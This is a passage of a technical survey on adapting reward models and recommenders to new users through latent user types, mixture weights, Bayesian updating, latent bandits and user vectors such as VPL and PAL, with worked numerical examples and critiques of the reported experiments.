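| Income | State | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Same address as a year ago | State | 75.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |

The gain over ordinary training ranges from 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs, to almost 11. Three of the six other methods were given the true types during training. They were designed to produce a single predictor that works across all types, so their lower scores suggest that adjusting to the new shares helped more than having the true types.

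However, the researchers constructed these shifts to fit the model. They changed the shares by resampling, which leaves each type's behaviour unchanged, and chose Puerto Rico and South Dakota because models trained on Californians did worst there. The largest gain was on commuting, where the proxy was an artificial variable that gave the correct state 95% of the time. Few real proxies are that reliable. The tests show that the correction can help when its assumptions hold and the shift is large. They don't show how often real domains differ in this way, and none of them used preference data.

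### Methods that need more variables

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues avoid the weak overlap assumption by using a second extra variable, a *concept*, which must account for all of the input's influence on the label within each subgroup. In a hospital, the input might be the raw patient record, the concept might be a physician's summary of it, and the proxy might be the region where the patient lives.

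Among patients with the same concept value, the input, proxy and label are then independent given the subgroup, so they serve the same purpose as three answers from one rater. The method compares two tables of how often each input occurs with each proxy value, one for all these patients and one for those with the disease. Each subgroup's contribution to the disease table is its contribution to the full table multiplied by its disease rate. An eigendecomposition finds these rates and separates the subgroups if the rates differ.

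In a simulated test of the method, one subgroup's share rose from 10% to 90%. Models were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An unadapted model scored 0.686, and a neural version of the method scored 0.813. Using the true subgroups in training raised the score to 0.917, almost the same as training on labelled data from the new domain (0.919), so most of the method's remaining shortfall came from estimating the subgroups. Black-box shift estimation applied to the labels themselves scored only 0.679, because the mix of subgroups had changed, not just the frequency of the labels.

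Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, make the prediction without estimating the types or their shares. Suppose that in one country 65% of users live in cities and 69% prefer reply 1, while in another both figures are 55%. A ten-point fall in the share of city dwellers goes with a 14-point fall in the preference for reply 1, so in a new country where 45% live in cities, we would expect 41% to prefer reply 1. Marginalising with 30% type A and 70% type B also gives 41%.

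Tsai and colleagues do this with a *bridge function*, which assigns a number to each proxy value for a given input. Here the number is 1.18 for city dwellers and −0.22 for everyone else, so the weighted average is 0.45 × 1.18 − 0.55 × 0.22 = 0.41. The individual numbers are not probabilities, and only their average has a meaning. With K types, the method needs at least K proxy values and at least K labelled domains whose shares of those types differ enough. A second version needs only one labelled domain but also requires a concept.

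The methods need different data:

| Method | From known domains | From the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Inputs, labels, proxy and concept from one domain | Inputs |
| Tsai and colleagues, with a concept | Inputs, labels, proxy and concept from one domain | Inputs, proxy and concept |
| Tsai and colleagues, several domains | Inputs, labels and proxy from each domain | Inputs and proxy |
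| Prashant and colleagues, with a proxy | Inputs, labels and proxy from one domain | Inputs |
| Prashant and colleagues, several domains | Inputs from each domain, labels from one | Inputs |

In the census tests, Prashant and colleagues compared their method with the several-domain version of Tsai and colleagues' method. They substituted random noise for whichever variable was missing, and memory limits restricted Tsai and colleagues' method to 5,000 training examples. Its lower scores are therefore weak evidence of how it performs with the data it was designed for.

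Tsai and colleagues also tried both versions on chest X-rays, predicting whether the radiologist had found nothing abnormal. They resampled the data so that 10% of women and 90% of men in the source domain had a clear X-ray, then changed these proportions. Patient age was the proxy and the radiologist's report was the concept. The version with a concept recovered much of the accuracy of a model trained on the new domain. The version with several domains was barely better than training on the pooled data. It had only two source domains, where 10% and 20% of women had a clear X-ray, and extrapolating from two such similar domains to a very different one is unreliable. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the domains were too few or too similar for such noisy data.

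For a chatbot, the concept is the hardest of these variables to find, because it would have to explain everything about how the two replies affect a given type's choice. Proxies such as country or language are easier to obtain, but people of the same type in different countries may write about different things, which would violate the independence assumption.

### Using the whole batch as an input

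A model can also learn from many labelled domains how the right predictions depend on the mix of inputs. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) gives the predictor both each input and a summary of the unlabelled batch it belongs to. The method uses no types, weights or proxies.

Their example is sorting blood cells. A machine measures thousands of cells from a patient, and a pathologist marks those of a certain type, such as lymphocytes. The measurements vary between patients, so a fixed boundary between cell types would misclassify some cells. The pathologist therefore looks at all of the patient's measurements before drawing the boundary. A laboratory has records of many patients whose cells experts have already sorted, and each patient is a domain.

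The method compares two cells with a kernel, a function that measures similarity. It multiplies the similarity of the cells by the similarity of their patients' batches. If the cells have a similarity of 0.8 and the batches 0.9, the product is 0.72, and one cell's label strongly influences the prediction for the other. If the batches have a similarity of only 0.1, the product is 0.08, and the label has little influence. A new patient's cells therefore get their labels mainly from similar cells in similar patients.

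Blanchard and colleagues prove that the best predictor of this form does as well as one designed for the new domain if a domain's input distribution determines how its labels depend on its inputs. A latent shift meets this condition when the types' input distributions are linearly independent, because the domain's input distribution then determines the shares, and the shares determine the correction. In the parish example, a model trained on many countries could learn that reply 1 is less popular in countries where more prompts mention a parish, and apply this even to prompts that don't mention one.

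Learning such a relationship takes many labelled domains, whereas the explicit correction can work with one. Blanchard and colleagues report better results than pooling on artificial data and three real applications. In simulations by Tsai and colleagues with only three source domains, however, an earlier version of the method had AUROCs of 0.585, 0.805 and 0.800 on three tasks, compared with 0.803, 0.894 and 0.848 for a model trained on the pooled data and 0.885, 0.932 and 0.857 for the bridge function.

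The condition fails if users in two countries send the same prompts but prefer different replies. Their batches then look identical, so any method that uses only the inputs must make the same predictions for both.

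## Setting the weights from a few labels by the new user

Even when two people send the same prompts, a few of their choices can distinguish them. A mixture can learn from very few choices because its components stay fixed, leaving only K − 1 free weights to estimate.

### Updating the weights by Bayes' rule

Let π_k be the weight on component k before the user has chosen anything. It might be the component's share of the training users, or an estimate from the prompt or from an unlabelled batch. The user then labels n comparisons. If the labels are independent once we know the user's type, the probability that a person of type k gives all of them is a product, and the E-step's formula for responsibilities gives the new weights:

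$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, k)}{\sum_j \pi_j \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, j)}.$$

The only difference is that this person's labels played no part in fitting the components.

In the worked example, types A and B make up 70% and 30% of the population and prefer reply 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. Before choosing a reply for a newcomer, we ask them to compare two replies to a different prompt. They pick the one that type A picks with probability 0.2 and type B with probability 0.7. The weight on A becomes

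0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.40.

On another prompt, the new user again makes a choice that has probability 0.2 under A and 0.7 otherwise. The weight on A falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16.

| Choices seen | Weight on A | Predicted probability of preferring reply 1 | Reply to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 2 |
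| 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 2 |

Each choice multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.2/0.7, so the order of the choices doesn't matter and the system only needs to store the current weights.

This newcomer's answers happened to be informative, but other newcomers' answers will point to the wrong type. Averaged over all newcomers, asking one such question raises the share who get the reply they prefer from 69% to only 70.4%. Two questions raise it to 76%, five to 81% and ten to 84%. Knowing the type for certain would raise it to 87%.

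### Hedge and the temperature

The Hedge rule multiplies each component's weight by exp(−loss/τ) after every label and rescales the weights to sum to one. The log loss of component k on a label is −ln p(y | x, k), so with τ = 1 the multiplier is

$$e^{-(-\ln p(y\mid x,k))} = p(y \mid x, k),$$

which is the factor in Bayes' rule. For other values of τ, the multiplier is p(y | x, k) raised to the power 1/τ. MiCRo's router training used values far below 1, whereas a value above 1 makes each label count for less.

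Bayes' rule is the right way to update if the components' probabilities are correct, but fitted components are often overconfident. Suppose the fitted component for type A gives the newcomer's first choice a probability of 0.02, but the true probability is 0.2. With τ = 1, this choice lowers the weight on A to 0.06 instead of the correct 0.40. With τ = 2, the weight falls only to 0.28.

A larger τ also helps when the labels are not independent. If the new user's two choices concern nearly identical prompts, the second adds almost no information, but the product counts it in full and lowers the weight on A to 0.16. With τ = 2, the two choices together lower the weight to 0.40, which is the correct value after one choice.

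But if the components are accurate and the labels are independent, a large τ wastes labels. It also doesn't correct the components' predictions. A developer can choose τ by treating some held-out users as new users, updating the weights on a few of their labels, and scoring the predictions on their remaining labels.

### HyRe: reweighting an ensemble

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this kind of update on reward models. Its method, HyRe, attaches 100 small prediction heads to one pretrained reward model and trains them all on the same pooled comparisons from UltraFeedback. Each head's output includes the output of its own fixed, randomly initialised network, so the heads can fit the same data in different ways, but they do not represent types of user.

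For a new user or task, HyRe starts with equal weights and counts each head's errors on a few labelled comparisons. It then sets the weights in proportion to exp(−errors), so each error multiplies a head's weight by 0.37 before normalisation. The final prediction is the weighted average of the heads' predictions. Bayes' rule would give the same weights if the probability each head assigned to its favoured reply were replaced by 0.73.

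This limit on the influence of a single label improved accuracy. On one set of prompts that a chatbot should refuse to answer, ten labels raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% with error counts, but only to 62.3% with log loss. Error counts also did better on two other datasets, though by smaller margins. Lee and colleagues explain that log loss has no upper limit, so a single unusual or mislabelled example can reduce a good head's weight to almost zero. Among the temperatures they tried, τ = 1 worked best with five or more labels. At 0.1 or below, almost all the weight went to one head, and at 5 or above the weights stayed close to equal.

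The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, with labels drawn separately from each dataset in the benchmark. The best possible weights come from the test answers, so their accuracy is the most that reweighting could achieve.

| | 2-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe, 1 label | 86.5% | 94.3% |
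| HyRe, 5 labels | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| HyRe, 10 labels | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best possible weights | 93.1% | 97.2% |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that one to five labels are enough to beat the best reward models of each size. For the smaller model, though, one label made the predictions worse, and five only just made up for the accuracy lost by switching to an ensemble.

A harder test used Anthropic's data, in which replies are compared on helpfulness or harmlessness, two criteria that often favour opposite replies. HyRe raised the ensemble's accuracy on harmlessness from 50.9% to 57.7%, but a model fine-tuned on the harmlessness data reached 73.3%, so the heads evidently captured only part of the criterion. Reweighting brought no improvement on four datasets from WILDS, a collection of tests in which the domain changes, for example to wildlife photographs from new cameras. Lee and colleagues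 suggest that none of the heads had learned what the new domains required.

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) later found even smaller gains when it tested several methods on five simulated users, each defined by a set of weights on ten existing reward models. With 50 labels per user, HyRe's average accuracy rose by 0.17 points to 93.7%, but predictions got worse for three of the five users. MiCRo and an ordinary mixture of experts lost accuracy after adaptation. The paper's own method, a mixture with sparse components, gained the most. The test left little room for improvement because each comparison was between a user's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked replies, and a single shared reward was already 92.4% accurate.

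### Learning the type while acting

HyRe collects labels, then makes predictions. A recommender usually has to do both at once, because it learns about users from their reactions to its recommendations. This is a *bandit* problem, in which the system picks one option each round and observes only that option's reward. Its *regret* is the total reward it loses compared with always picking the best option for that user. In a *latent bandit*, the best option depends on the user's hidden type, and the system has already learned how each type responds.

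In *Latent Contextual Bandits and their Application to Personalized Recommendations for New Users*, Zhou and Brunskill (2016) fit the types to earlier users' reactions. They assume that every user belongs to exactly one type and that the expected reward is a linear function of the item's features, with different coefficients for each type. Each fitted type gives a policy that recommends whatever that type would like best. For a new user, a bandit algorithm chooses among these policies and shifts towards those whose recommendations the user likes.

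With N types and K options per round, the regret for a user seen T times provably grows at most in proportion to √(T · min(K, N) · ln N). Learning each user's coefficients from scratch gives a bound proportional to the number of features, which is often much larger.

They tested the method by replaying a month of recorded clicks from 500,000 readers of Yahoo news. The options were 21 news categories, and the system had 20 interactions with each of 10,000 new readers. These readers clicked about 10% more often with 30 types than with a single model for everyone, and about 5% more often with 15 types. In a live pilot, five people using the new method clicked on 38% of the recommended articles, while five others using the single model clicked on 20%. This is encouraging, but ten people are too few to show how large the benefit is.

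*Latent Bandits Revisited* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called Thompson sampling. In each round, the algorithm draws a type at random according to the current Bayesian weights, recommends that type's favourite option and updates the weights with the user's response. With a weight of 0.70 on type A, it would give reply 2 to 30% of newcomers, so only 58% would get the reply they prefer in that round, compared with 69% if everyone got reply 1. The algorithm tries reply 2 despite this loss because a user's response only provides information about the option shown, so always showing the current favourite might never reveal that another option was better.

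With accurate components, the regret after n rounds is at most

$$3K + 2\sigma\sqrt{6Kn\ln n},$$

where K is again the number of types and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The number of options doesn't appear, so a few types can make a very large catalogue manageable. If the components' average rewards are wrong by up to ε, the bound increases by 2nε. This term grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because more data about the user's type can't correct a mistake in the component itself. With an error of 0.05 and 500 rounds, the extra regret could be as high as 50.

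Hong and colleagues therefore developed a version that also treats each component's rewards as uncertain and updates its estimates of them with data from the user. When the rewards are Gaussian, this version adds the variance of the component's error to the variance of the noise. For a single observation, this has the same effect on the weights as a larger τ. In their simulation with large errors, the standard deviations were 0.2 for the error and 0.5 for the noise, which corresponds to τ = 1 + 0.04/0.25 = 1.16.

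In that simulation, the cautious version earned more than the one that trusted its components. The difference mattered most in the worst 10% of runs, where the cautious version did better than learning from scratch, which in turn did better than trusting the components. The results were similar with five types of user fitted to MovieLens film ratings. Both versions adapted faster than learning from scratch, and the cautious one reached the highest ratings, especially for the users who were served worst. The researchers generated the users' responses from a model of the ratings, so this test was also partly a simulation.

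People of the same type may also use rating scales differently. *Latent Preference Bandits*, from 2025, gives the example of two patients who do best on the same treatments but rate their pain differently because one tolerates it better. Its method therefore requires only each type's ranking of the options. For each type, it finds the average rewards that best fit the user's ratings while keeping that ranking, and gives more weight to the types that fit well.

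Suppose type A prefers film X to film Y, type B prefers Y to X, and the two types start with equal weights. A user rates X at 2 and Y at 3. Type B's order fits these ratings perfectly. The best fit for type A gives both films 2.5, which misses each rating by half a point. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the weight on B rises to 0.56. A more generous user who rates the films 7 and 8 gets the same weights.

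*Latent Preference Bandits* reports simulations in which its algorithm had regret similar to that of Hong and colleagues' algorithm when everyone used the same scale, although the older algorithm, which was given the exact average rewards, settled faster. When scales differed, the new algorithm had lower regret. Tests based on film ratings gave the same pattern. The paper doesn't prove a regret bound. The new algorithm's advantage would probably be smaller for reward models, because comparing two replies doesn't involve a rating scale. But people can still differ in how consistently they choose, and the algorithm's order constraints would allow for that.

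### Choosing what to ask

If the system can ask questions before it replies, it should ask the ones whose answers depend most on the user's type. These are not always the questions whose answers are hardest to predict. In the worked example, types A and B give a particular answer with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7, and the overall probability of that answer is 0.35. If both types were equally likely to give either answer to another question, its answer would be harder to predict but would leave the weights unchanged.

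*Information gain* is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the type. Before any questions, the uncertainty between A and B is 0.88 bits. The question with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7 removes 0.16 bits on average, and the evenly split question removes none. The most useful question changes with the weights, so the system recalculates the gains after each answer.

CAPE, a method Bose and colleagues released in February 2026, does this. It uses the complete preference profiles of earlier users to learn which preferences go together. It asks a new user up to five questions, such as whether they want a conversational tone, and predicts their remaining preferences from the answers. GPT-4.1 then writes a reply to suit the predicted profile. The framework allows for a mixture of user types with the Bayesian update above, but the reported results come from a linear regression that predicts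 each preference from the answers so far.

The main result is 80.8% alignment with users' true preferences, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. A reply written without any information about the user scores 0% on this scale, and a reply written from the user's full profile scores 100%. The two results are averages over sets of medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems.

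Bose and colleagues simulated the users. They took 100 problems from each set and 50 user profiles per problem from an existing benchmark, PrefDisco. They removed very rare preferences and those that appeared in at least 10% of the problems. The remaining profiles contained two to four preferences on average, from a list of 20 to 30. The users answered only what they were asked. GPT-4.1 also judged how well each reply matched the profile. The test doesn't cover users who contradict themselves or change their minds, as real users may.

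Reinforcement learning was also a weak baseline. On the math problems, the trained model asked every user the same questions. Replying to everyone based on the average profile, with no questions, scored 75.5% and beat reinforcement learning on three of the four sets. CAPE's five questions improved on that score by about five points, roughly a fifth of the gap between using the average profile and using the true one.

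Most of this improvement came from using the correlations between preferences. When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations, alignment stayed close to that of the average profile however many questions the system asked. With the correlations, five random questions closed 21% of the remaining distance and five carefully chosen ones closed 24%. The difference is about the gain from asking one more question.

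### Starting without any earlier users

All these methods learn from earlier users, but a new product has none. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) instead gets its starting point from a language model. It has no components to weight, so it estimates each user's coefficients directly, using a version of the Bradley-Terry rule that allows more than two options.

The language model takes a description of the task and any information about the user, and predicts the trade-offs this person would probably make. For a Swiss train passenger, it might estimate that they would pay 30 francs to save an hour. A minute is then worth half a franc, so the coefficient for a minute of travel is half the coefficient for a franc of cost. The method centres a normal distribution on these coefficients and updates it by Bayes' rule as the user makes choices.

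The tests used real people's choices in seven datasets on travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Before seeing any of a user's choices, the method predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a prior centred on zero. The largest gains partly reflect a poor baseline, because the zero-centred prior did worse than guessing on the two travel datasets. For London travellers, the zero-centred prior was right 22% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 62% for the language model's prior. A model fitted to other travellers' choices reached 78%.

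When Arcanjo and colleagues prompted the language model for a plausible range for each trade-off, the ranges were too narrow. They had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the system learned from a user's choices as quickly as it did with a fixed, broad spread, so they used the fixed spread for every dataset. Information about the individual made little difference on most datasets, so the language model mainly contributed general knowledge of the task.

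The advantage is short-lived, and on three datasets the zero-centred prior caught up in accuracy after a single observed choice. Arcanjo and colleagues also compared the method with models fitted to surveys of different sizes. In log loss, the language model's prior performed as well as a model fitted to between about 6 and 40 surveyed users. In accuracy, it matched a model fitted to at most about six users on every dataset except beer, where it matched one fitted to about 65.

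## Describing users by continuous vectors instead of types

A mixture suits a population that falls into a few groups, but many tastes vary independently. Someone who likes long replies may prefer a formal or a casual tone, and may or may not want worked examples. Three such two-way preferences make eight types of user, and thirteen make 8,192, most of which would have no raters in the training data. A list of thirteen numbers, one for each taste, can describe any of these users.

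A vector can also express a combination of tastes that no component has. Suppose one component rewards detail and another rewards formality, and each scores reply 1 higher than reply 2 by 1. Both predict that reply 1 wins with probability σ(1) = 0.73, so a mixture of them predicts 0.73 whatever its weights. For a user who has both tastes at full strength, a vector lets us add the two differences and predict σ(2) = 0.88.

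### From a sum to an integral

If a vector z describes the user, the marginalising formula becomes

$$p(y \mid x, e) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid e)\, dz.$$

As before, e must matter only through the latent variable, which is now z. The density p(z | e) replaces the mixture weights. If we know nothing about the user, this density is the *prior* p(z), which describes how users vary across the population. The integral rarely has an exact solution, but we can approximate it by drawing 1,000 vectors from the density and averaging their predictions, which amounts to a mixture of 1,000 equally weighted components.

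Many methods skip the integral and use a single best estimate of z. Suppose the reward difference between two replies is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The best estimate gives σ(1) = 0.73, while the integral gives 0.65. Both favour reply 1, and they always favour the same reply when the distribution of the reward difference is symmetric. The shortcut makes this prediction overconfident but does not change the chosen reply.

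### Reward-feature models

Barreto and colleagues use the simplest kind of vector model. A network computes d features φ(x, a) of a reply, each user h has d coefficients w_h, and the reward is their inner product:

$$r_h(x,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{h,i}\,\phi_i(x,a).$$

The developer first fits the network and the raters' coefficients together, using comparisons labeled with rater identifiers. For a new user, the developer freezes the network and fits only that user's coefficients, w_h. The probability of a choice is then the logistic function of a weighted sum of feature differences, so this step is ordinary logistic regression. Its loss is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local optimum, as EM can.

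Suppose there are two features, length and formality, and the newcomer starts at w = (1, 0), which means they like length and don't care about formality. They choose a short formal reply over a long casual one, a feature difference of (−1, 1). The model gave this choice a probability of σ(−1) = 0.27. One gradient step of size 1 adds 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 times the feature difference, which changes w to (0.27, 0.73). Both coefficients move because we can't tell from one choice whether the newcomer dislikes length or likes formality. Comparing two equally formal replies of different lengths would help separate the two explanations.

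This ambiguity becomes severe when there are more features than labels. With 32 features and ten labels, some vector will almost always predict all ten choices correctly, and doubling its coefficients improves the fit. The regression then has no finite solution, and the result depends on where fitting starts, when it stops and how strongly it penalises large coefficients. The average of the raters' vectors is a sensible starting point. The developer can also learn the starting point, a form of *meta-learning*, by treating each training rater as a newcomer, taking a few gradient steps on some of their labels, and adjusting the starting point to improve predictions of the rest.

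Barreto and colleagues suggest reading each feature as a criterion that people use, but different sets of features can fit the data equally well. Doubling a feature and halving everyone's coefficient for it leaves every prediction the same, as does mixing several features and adjusting the users' vectors to compensate. The features can therefore predict well without matching any criterion a person would recognise.

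Two other groups proposed almost the same model at the same time, calling their versions LoRe and PReF. According to Barreto and colleagues, LoRe requires each user's coefficients to be non-negative and sum to one, while PReF aims to make the model easier to fit. PReF starts training from a singular value decomposition of the data matrix and selects which comparisons to show a new user. LoRe's restriction leaves fewer ways to fit a few labels, but it also limits the range of predictions, as the mixture does. In the example of detail and formality, LoRe would predict 0.73 for every user.

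### Tests on simulated newcomers

To test adaptation, Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable properties of a reply, such as length or number of adverbs. Each simulated user liked or disliked each property and always chose the reply with the higher total. The model had to learn its own features from the choices of 60 raters on about 61,000 pairs of replies from UltraFeedback. The researchers then drew 500 new users from the same population, in which each user had a 70% chance of liking each property. The table shows the accuracy of a model with 32 features.

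| Labels from each new user | Accuracy on other comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A shared reward with no labels from the user reached 62.6% accuracy, so adapting with five labels or fewer was worse than not adapting. Barreto and colleagues point out that many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes can explain the same few choices. A comparison provides at most one bit, and identifying one of these users takes 11.5 bits on average. This explains why a few labels are not enough, but not why accuracy rises so sharply between five and ten labels.

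Learning the features from labels that identify the rater seems to have been essential. When the researchers refitted the last layer of the shared reward model to ten labels from each user, accuracy barely changed, at 62.9%. Their explanation is that features learned without distinguishing raters do not capture how people differ. The number of features may also have contributed, because the shared model had 1,024 coefficients to fit from those ten labels. Models that kept the language model frozen and computed the features with a small neural network did even worse, at 52% to 55%, and reached only 56% or 57% with 100 labels.

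Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given the ten labelled examples in their prompts. Both are old models, and a preference for adverbs is an odd thing to look for. On a simulated user who cared only about helpfulness, Gemini was right 63% of the time without examples and 62% with ten.

Accuracy improved as the number of raters rose from 20 to 100, in line with the earlier bound on raters and labels. When the raters had a different mix of likes and dislikes from the users, both models lost accuracy, but the shared reward lost much more. The shared reward averages the raters' preferences, so it depends on their mix, whereas the features remain useful as long as some raters differ on each property.

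Another test used existing reward models in place of human users. Eight public models labelled UltraFeedback, and ten had scored the replies in another dataset, PersonalLLM. The researchers treated each model in turn as the new user, with 50 labels for adaptation, and the others as the known raters. The reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both the shared reward and its refitted version in most cases. Because reward models tend to agree, the researchers kept only pairs on which at least three of them differed from the majority. The test therefore shows how well the method handles disagreement, but exaggerates how often disagreement would matter.

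Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real people, because each reward model averages out the differences among many raters. But all the new users in these tests were programs, and the simulated users never chose inconsistently. Eldagla and colleagues' results on real users suggest the opposite.

### Variational preference learning

A developer can train a network to map a new user's labels to a distribution over vectors, instead of fitting a vector to each new user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of this kind, called VPL. Its *encoder* takes a few labelled comparisons C from one user and returns a normal distribution q(z | C). A second network computes the reward from a reply and a vector z drawn from this distribution. The vector can affect the reward in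 any way the network can learn, not only through an inner product.

Training can't maximise the probability of the labels directly, because that would require solving the integral for every comparison. It maximises a lower bound on the log probability instead:

$$\log p(y\mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C)}\big[\log p(y\mid x,z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

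The first term on the right side increases as the networks get better at predicting another of the user's choices from the vector. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior. This penalty keeps the vectors of different users in the same region, so that vectors drawn from the prior resemble those of real users.

In one test, each "user" was a rating criterion from UltraFeedback, and only pairs on which the criteria disagreed were used. With two criteria, helpfulness and honesty, VPL built on a 7-billion-parameter model predicted 76.4% of choices, against 47.2% for a shared reward. With four criteria and a much smaller model, VPL predicted 61.5% and the shared reward 53.5%. The encoder saw two to eight labels. But the training labels came from the same criteria, so the test measured whether VPL could recognise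 a known type of user. Barreto and colleagues' linear model scored 61.6% on the four-criterion task, so VPL's more flexible reward had no visible benefit there.

When a new user has given no labels, we can draw vectors from the prior and average the predictions. Poddar and colleagues draw from the prior when they train a policy to follow many different users. The accuracy of the averaged prediction for a new user depends on how closely the prior matches the vectors that the encoder produces. If the encoder places two groups of users near −2 and +2 and the prior is a standard normal distribution, 68% of the draws fall between −1 and 1, where the reward network was trained on very few users. Averaging over the stored vectors of the training raters instead avoids this problem.

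Their noise test gives some idea of how VPL behaves without information. They reversed some of the newcomer's labels before giving them to the encoder. VPL was still more accurate than the shared reward with a quarter of the labels reversed, and about as accurate with half reversed, at which point the labels carried no information.

### When the reward stops depending on the user

Models of this kind can fail through *posterior collapse*, in which the encoder returns the prior for every user and the reward network ignores z. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports that VPL collapses when each user gives little feedback, and credits the finding to Kim and Kim.

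The bound shows why this can happen. If the encoder places a user at a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the prior is a standard normal, the penalty is 0.82. But knowing the user can reduce the average log loss on one comparison by at most ln 2 = 0.69, the loss from guessing. More generally, the penalty is on average at least as large as the information that the vector carries about the user, and that information limits how much the vector can improve one prediction. If training applies the full penalty to every predicted label, as the formula does, using the vector doesn't improve the bound, provided that a shared reward can match the population's shares.

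The calculation changes if one penalty covers several predictions for the same user. A penalty of 0.82 spread over ten labels is only 0.08 per label. Multiplying the penalty by a coefficient below one also reduces it. The penalty per label is larger for users with few labels, which fits the report of collapse under sparse feedback. VPL's encoder did separate the users in Poddar and colleagues' tests, so training can avoid collapse. A developer can check for collapse by giving the model one user's labels when predicting another's choices. If accuracy doesn't fall, the predicted reward doesn't depend on the user.

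### Prototypes between types and vectors

*PAL* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) describes each user as a blend of K *prototypes*, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In one version, each prototype is an ideal point in a space of replies, the user's ideal point is the weighted average of the prototypes, and replies closer to that point get a higher reward. In the other, each prototype is a function that maps the prompt to a direction, and the reward measures how well the reply matches the weighted average of these directions. A user with all the weight on one prototype is a pure type. Adding a new user requires fitting only the K weights.

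PAL's weights look like mixture weights but can lead to a different reply, because PAL blends the tastes before computing a probability. Suppose prototype 1 gives reply 1 a reward 3 higher than reply 2, prototype 2 gives it a reward 1 lower, and the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. In the second version, the blended difference is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2, so reply 1 wins with probability 0.55. A mixture averages the two prototypes' probabilities, σ(3) = 0.95 and σ(−1) = 0.27, with the same weights and gets 0.47, which favours reply 2. Blending is right for one person who holds both tastes, but if the user belongs to a single type and has a 30% chance of being the first, the mixture is right.

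The difference matters most before a newcomer has labelled anything. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from the average of the known users. Suppose half of all users think the ideal reply is 100 words long and half think 300. The average ideal is 200 words, so the model would predict that a newcomer will choose a 200-word reply over a 300-word one. But only the first half of users would make that choice, and marginalising over the two halves correctly predicts an even split.

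In Chen and colleagues' main test on unseen users, a majority of simulated users preferred longer summaries of Reddit posts and a minority preferred shorter ones. With ten labels from each new user, PAL correctly predicted 91.6% of choices, close to its 92.8% for known users. P-DPO, an earlier personalised method, scored 91% on known users but only 55% on new ones. P-DPO treats all unseen users alike, so most of the reported 36-point gap comes from using the new user's labels at all. The simulated users also belonged to two pure types, and PAL had two prototypes, so the test doesn't show whether PAL can place a user between the two types.

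They also prove a bound for the ideal-point version with a linear map. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess loss on new users is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}},$$

where D is the dimension of the text representation, N the number of training users and m the number of labels from each user. The newcomer's part depends on K and not on D, which is why few labels can suffice. The shared part is much more demanding. With D = 1,000, the bound becomes informative only with millions of training users, although the experiments worked with far fewer. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to a newcomer whose tastes lie outside the range that the prototypes span.

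### Placing a newcomer among similar users

Another way to avoid fitting a vector from scratch is to use the vectors of people who made similar choices. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) connects each rater to the replies they chose and rejected. A graph neural network then repeatedly updates each rater's vector from the vectors of those replies, and each reply's vector from the vectors of its raters. Two people who never judged the same reply can still influence each other's vectors through a third person whose choices overlap with both. The rater's vector also determines which of several small sets of additional weights the reward model uses.

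For a newcomer, CoPL finds earlier raters who chose some of the same replies and checks how well each one's predicted preferences explain the newcomer's labels. The newcomer's vector is the weighted average of these raters' vectors, with weights

$$v_u \propto \Big[\prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x_i, u)\Big]^{1/\kappa}.$$

With κ = 1, this is Bayes' rule with every neighbouring rater as a component of equal prior weight, and κ plays the same role as the temperature τ in Hedge. However, CoPL averages the raters' vectors, whereas the marginalising formula would average their predictions.

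CoPL requires a new user to judge replies that other people have already judged. In its tests, 10,000 simulated users each labelled about 8 or 16 pairs from a set of 25,993. With eight labels per user, about three people had judged each pair, so a new user with eight labels would have a pair in common with about 25 earlier users. VPL's tests were easier because they drew the new user's pairs from a pool of 16 or 100. Choi and colleagues report that CoPL beat both VPL and PAL on known and unseen users. However, their simulated users belonged to only two or four groups, each following one rating criterion, so finding users similar to a new one largely meant finding the right group.

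### Keeping the uncertainty about the user

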